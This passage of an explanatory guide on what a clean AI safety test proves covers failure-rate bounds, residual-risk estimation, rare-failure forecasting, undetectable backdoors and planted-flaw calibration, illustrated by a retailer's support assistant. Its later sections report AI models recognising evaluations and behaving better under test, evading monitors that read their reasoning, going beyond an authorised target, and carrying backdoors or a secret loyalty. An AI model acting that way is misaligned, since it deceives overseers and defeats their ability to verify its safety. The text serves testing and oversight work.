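The vendor might also have updated the model between the two sets of runs. To guard against this, the tester could keep a test copy with the old permission and alternate runs between the two versions, so that any change in the model would affect both about equally.

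Changing two parts at once causes a similar problem. If the retailer had corrected the permission on the same day it told the model never to discuss other customers' orders, either change could explain the 0 in 40. The instruction might have suppressed the disclosures even though the permission repair failed, and the disclosures could return the next time someone edited the instructions. A retailer with customers' data at risk may reasonably make both changes immediately. The tester can still try each change separately on a test copy and search the index directly to see whether the permission now works.

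## Judging a test that finds nothing

After the repair, the support assistant disclosed nothing in 40 runs, and the retailer wants to know whether it can stop worrying. A yes would rely on the strong form of the claim, that partial understanding justifies confidence when a search finds nothing. A clean result justifies more confidence the more likely the tester was to find a flaw if one existed.

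### What zero failures can rule out

The earlier formula for the chance of missing a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, also works in reverse. To find the highest failure rate p that is still plausible after n clean, independent runs, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
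| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 clean runs, then, the assistant may still fail about once in a hundred. If 2,000 customers a day ask about late parcels, that would mean 20 disclosures a day. (For 40 runs, the Wilson interval gave a limit of about 9%. It is an approximation that divides its 5% error between both ends, while this bound puts all of it at the upper end.)

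As with the Wilson interval, the 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 1% of the time, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

The bound assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only a share s of them, the bound rises to about 3/(ns), so a bound of 1% becomes 2% when the judge misses half the failures.

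### Why the bound does not cover attackers

A clean result applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. If the tester sent one message 300 times, the bound applies to the failure rate for that message. If the tester drew 300 messages at random from customers' real questions, the bound applies to the average failure rate over such questions. Neither bound applies to the failure rate for the worst message someone could send.

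Suppose one customer question in 1,000 always makes the assistant disclose a stranger's order. The average failure rate is then 0.1%, and a random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of missing the dangerous one. If it does, the tester would correctly report that the average rate is probably below 1%, even though an attacker who discovered the question could send it repeatedly and succeed every time.

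Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts are not independent of the earlier ones. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers already know the inputs in the test set. More runs can't fix this, but reading the code sometimes can. If the tester confirms that the look-up code compares every order with the customer's account, the conclusion covers order numbers that nobody tried, including those an attacker would choose.

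### How often new behaviour still appears

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of runs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) showed how testers can also use the variety of behaviour they have seen, by borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many insect species only once has reason to think that many more remain uncaught, but if every species has turned up dozens of times, the survey is probably almost complete.

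Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each distinct path through a program as a species. The estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, is:

chance that the next test shows new behaviour ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, and n is the number of tests. In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs through an image-processing library in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths occurred exactly once. The estimated chance of a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate fell to one new path every 1.3 million inputs. A crash would also be new behaviour, so Böhme uses the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

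For the support assistant, a tester might hold 400 conversations and group them by the sequence of tools called. If 12 sequences occurred exactly once, the chance that the next conversation shows a new sequence is about 12/400, or 3%. This estimate helps the tester decide whether to continue testing, but it's a risky measure of safety because an email to a stranger can involve the same sequence as an email to the customer. If every sequence had occurred many times, the estimate would be zero, but 400 conversations without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.75%. The tester should report this zero-failure bound as well.

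The method also requires that the tester sample inputs in the same way throughout and that the same input always produce the same behaviour. If a program's behaviour varies at random, Böhme suggests treating the random events as part of the input. The estimate covers only inputs that the tester's method could generate.

Böhme tested the approach on six open-source programs, running ten 100-hour campaigns on each. Repeated campaigns on the same program gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of new behaviour. Estimates of the total number of paths came within 10% of the reference value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. The reference value was also an estimate, made at the end of the campaign, so the true error could be larger. For OpenSSL, a widely used security library, the fuzzer appeared to have found 93.3% of the paths after 48 hours but only 88.6%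 after 100 hours, even though it had found more paths by then.

Later work found that these estimates can be too high or too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk when a fuzzer learns from feedback, because the fuzzer's chance of finding a particular error rises over time. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. VeriGrey's search also learns from feedback, so a tester who wanted an estimate would do better to base it on a separate batch of conversations drawn by a fixed procedure.

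When the sampling is fixed, the estimate can be too high if one test reveals many new behaviours at once, as when it reaches a long stretch of unfamiliar code. Overestimating the risk wastes testing time, though underestimating it can leave the owner with an unsafe system. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth test raises the number of behaviours seen only once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability jumps to an impossible 10.21. The paper's alternative counts the tests that contain at least one behaviour seen only once, which gives 3/100, or 3%. On eight benchmark programs, its median error was a fifth of the older method's.

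### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A message that has always received a safe reply from a language model may still have a small chance of receiving an unsafe one, and that chance is another source of evidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these chances in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and used them to predict failures among far more messages than they had tested.

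For each message, they estimated the probability that the model's reply would show the failure. They then considered Q(n), the probability that only one message in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of n messages. For large n, they assume a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of n and a score, ψ:

ψ(n) = −log(−log Q(n))

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n. Rearranging gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

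Suppose, as an invented example, that the tester tries 1,000 messages. Each of the riskiest 1% has at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of causing a disclosure, and the single riskiest has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase in messages multiplies the exponent by three-quarters.

| Number of messages | Failure probability of the riskiest message | Basis |
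|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³, or 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.25), or 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.69), or 2.1% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 messages once would probably have seen no disclosures. After release, however, some customer's message might cause a disclosure about 2% of the time. Many messages that each have a tiny probability of causing a disclosure can also add up to a serious risk.

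Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information, using Claude models that are now old. Across their settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50. These were mostly errors in tiny probabilities, because the researchers measured the chance of one exact reply. In a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled complete replies, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

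Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind, and they occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many messages as the test, and forecasts beyond that range depend on the trend remaining linear.

The method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages. Its fitted line does not predict the risk from kinds of message that the tester never sampled, and Jones and colleagues do not cover attackers who adjust their requests to the model's replies. The method also needs test messages with a measurable risk of an unsafe reply. If 100 replies to each of 1,000 messages are all safe, the tester has run the model 100,000 times and still cannot fit a line, unless the vendor provides token probabilities that reveal smaller risks.

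### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Both kinds of estimate assume that what the tester has seen is a guide to what remains hidden. Someone who hides a flaw can make this assumption false. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest provider can train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with a backdoor that testers cannot feasibly detect. Anyone with the provider's secret key can then change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

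"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any classifier can be given a backdoor that a tester with black-box access cannot feasibly detect. Even if the tester can query both the original model and the altered one, they cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already relies on.

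The white-box result covers a narrower range of models and depends on more specialised assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. For two simple kinds of model, the researchers proved that even someone with all the weights and the training data could do essentially no better than guess whether a backdoor was present. The proof does not cover large language models, and under the black-box result a tester who could read the weights might still notice the change.

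These proofs rule out a general test that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. They don't show how common such backdoors are, and they don't make ordinary flaws harder to find. If an engineer forgets to check which account an order belongs to, the mistake isn't hidden behind a secret key, and a tester with two accounts can find it in minutes.

In practice, the retailer has to decide how far to trust the vendor that trained its model, but it can also limit what a compromised model could do. If the look-up code correctly checks every request, it would refuse to return another customer's order even if the model had a backdoor.

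### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly under test than on the road, as a warning about relying on tests before release. A language model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, described Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognising that researchers were testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did, but that clean result needs careful reading.

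Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised considering the results alongside the evidence that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw signs of this recognition in 41.1% of samples when the model used a lot of reasoning.

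Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but the two did about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz considers this a bad sign, because a similar score means less if the tests have become more misleading. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, where testers often look for signs that a model recognises an evaluation.

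A model may recognise that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation described to the model. It treats this separately from whether a model behaves better because it knows that it is being tested. It also warns that such reasoning may not remain visible in what the model writes, so counting explicit remarks could underestimate how often it occurs.

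Suppose the support assistant's model mentions a possible test in 41.1% of 300 clean runs, and the tester disregards those runs because the model may have behaved better than it would in real use. That leaves 177 runs, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.7%. If the model also recognised the test in most of the remaining 177 without mentioning it, the bound could be much higher, and the tester could not calculate it.

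Tests of ordinary code do not have this problem. The order look-up applies the same check whether or not the model suspects a test, so the model's suspicion doesn't weaken the evidence from direct requests to it. Tests that depend on the model's choices, such as where it sends an email, should look as much like normal use as possible. The tester could also run the same request in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, then compare the failure rates.

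### Calibrating a clean result with planted flaws

Planted flaws test the whole inspection, including the choice of inputs, the judge and the person who reads the results. Suppose the retailer makes ten test copies of its assistant, plants a different flaw in each, and gives them to the tester without revealing the flaws. The tester uses the usual method and budget and finds six. If the same method then finds nothing in the real assistant, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comparable flaw is still there:

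chance of a flaw after a clean result = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Here π is the chance of a flaw before the inspection and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes that an assistant with no flaw always gets a clean result, which is reasonable if the tester confirms every finding. With π = 30% and d = 60%:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 15%

The inspection has lowered the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to about 15%. The table shows how much this estimate depends on both numbers.

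| Chance of a flaw beforehand | After a clean result, if the method finds 30% of flaws | 60% of flaws | 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 51% | 38% | 13% |

Ten planted flaws give only a rough idea of the detection rate. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 is 31% to 83%, so the 15% could reasonably be from about 7% to 23%. The starting figure of 30% is a judgement, perhaps based on how often earlier inspections of similar systems found something. The tester should state it separately so that a reader who disagrees can substitute another number.

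The overall detection rate can hide large differences between parts of the system. Suppose the retailer planted ten flaws, and the tester found all four in the order look-up, two of the four in the use of the email tool and neither of the two in the memory. A clean result is then encouraging for the look-up but almost worthless for the memory. For a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the detection rate would be close to zero, so a clean result would barely change the estimated chance of a flaw. The same is true of the fixed tests that failed to detect a secret loyalty even when auditors knew when it appeared.

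Repeating the inspection may not help either. If a second attempt were independent of the first, another clean result would reduce the 15% to about 6%. But a method often misses the same flaw each time it is run, as happened with the smallest reversed risk factor in the clinical models. The money would usually be better spent on a different method with a known detection rate.

### What the report has to state

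To interpret a test that finds nothing, a reader needs to know what the tester could see, which parts the tests covered, how many runs there were, what share of planted flaws the method found and what nobody tested. Published results sometimes leave out even the simplest of these. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in Fortune (2026), found barely any details in the GPT-6 Astra system card about an internal test for hallucinations. The card did not give the number of test items, so readers could not calculate how much chance might have affected the score.

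The OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to set their coverage in advance. They should specify which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many inputs. Otherwise, a tester who runs out of time could decide afterwards that the untested parts were never in scope. Testers should also report how they chose the inputs, how often the judge misses failures, any signs that the model recognised the test, and the date and versions.

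For the support assistant, the central table of such a report might look like this:

| Part | Access | Tests | Failures | Planted flaws found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Source code and direct requests | Full reading of the account check, plus 50 requests between test accounts | 0 | 4 of 4 | Later changes to the code |
| Email tool | Traces | 300 conversations, each with a different customer question drawn at random | 0 | 2 of 4 | An average failure rate of up to 1%, and messages designed by an attacker |
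| Memory | Replies only | 40 conversations | 0 | 0 of 2 | Nearly everything, because the method missed both planted flaws |
| Output filter | None | None | Not tested | Not tested | Everything |

The retailer could reasonably rely on the look-up result until someone changes the code, but it should pay for better tests of the memory and the filter before treating either as safe.
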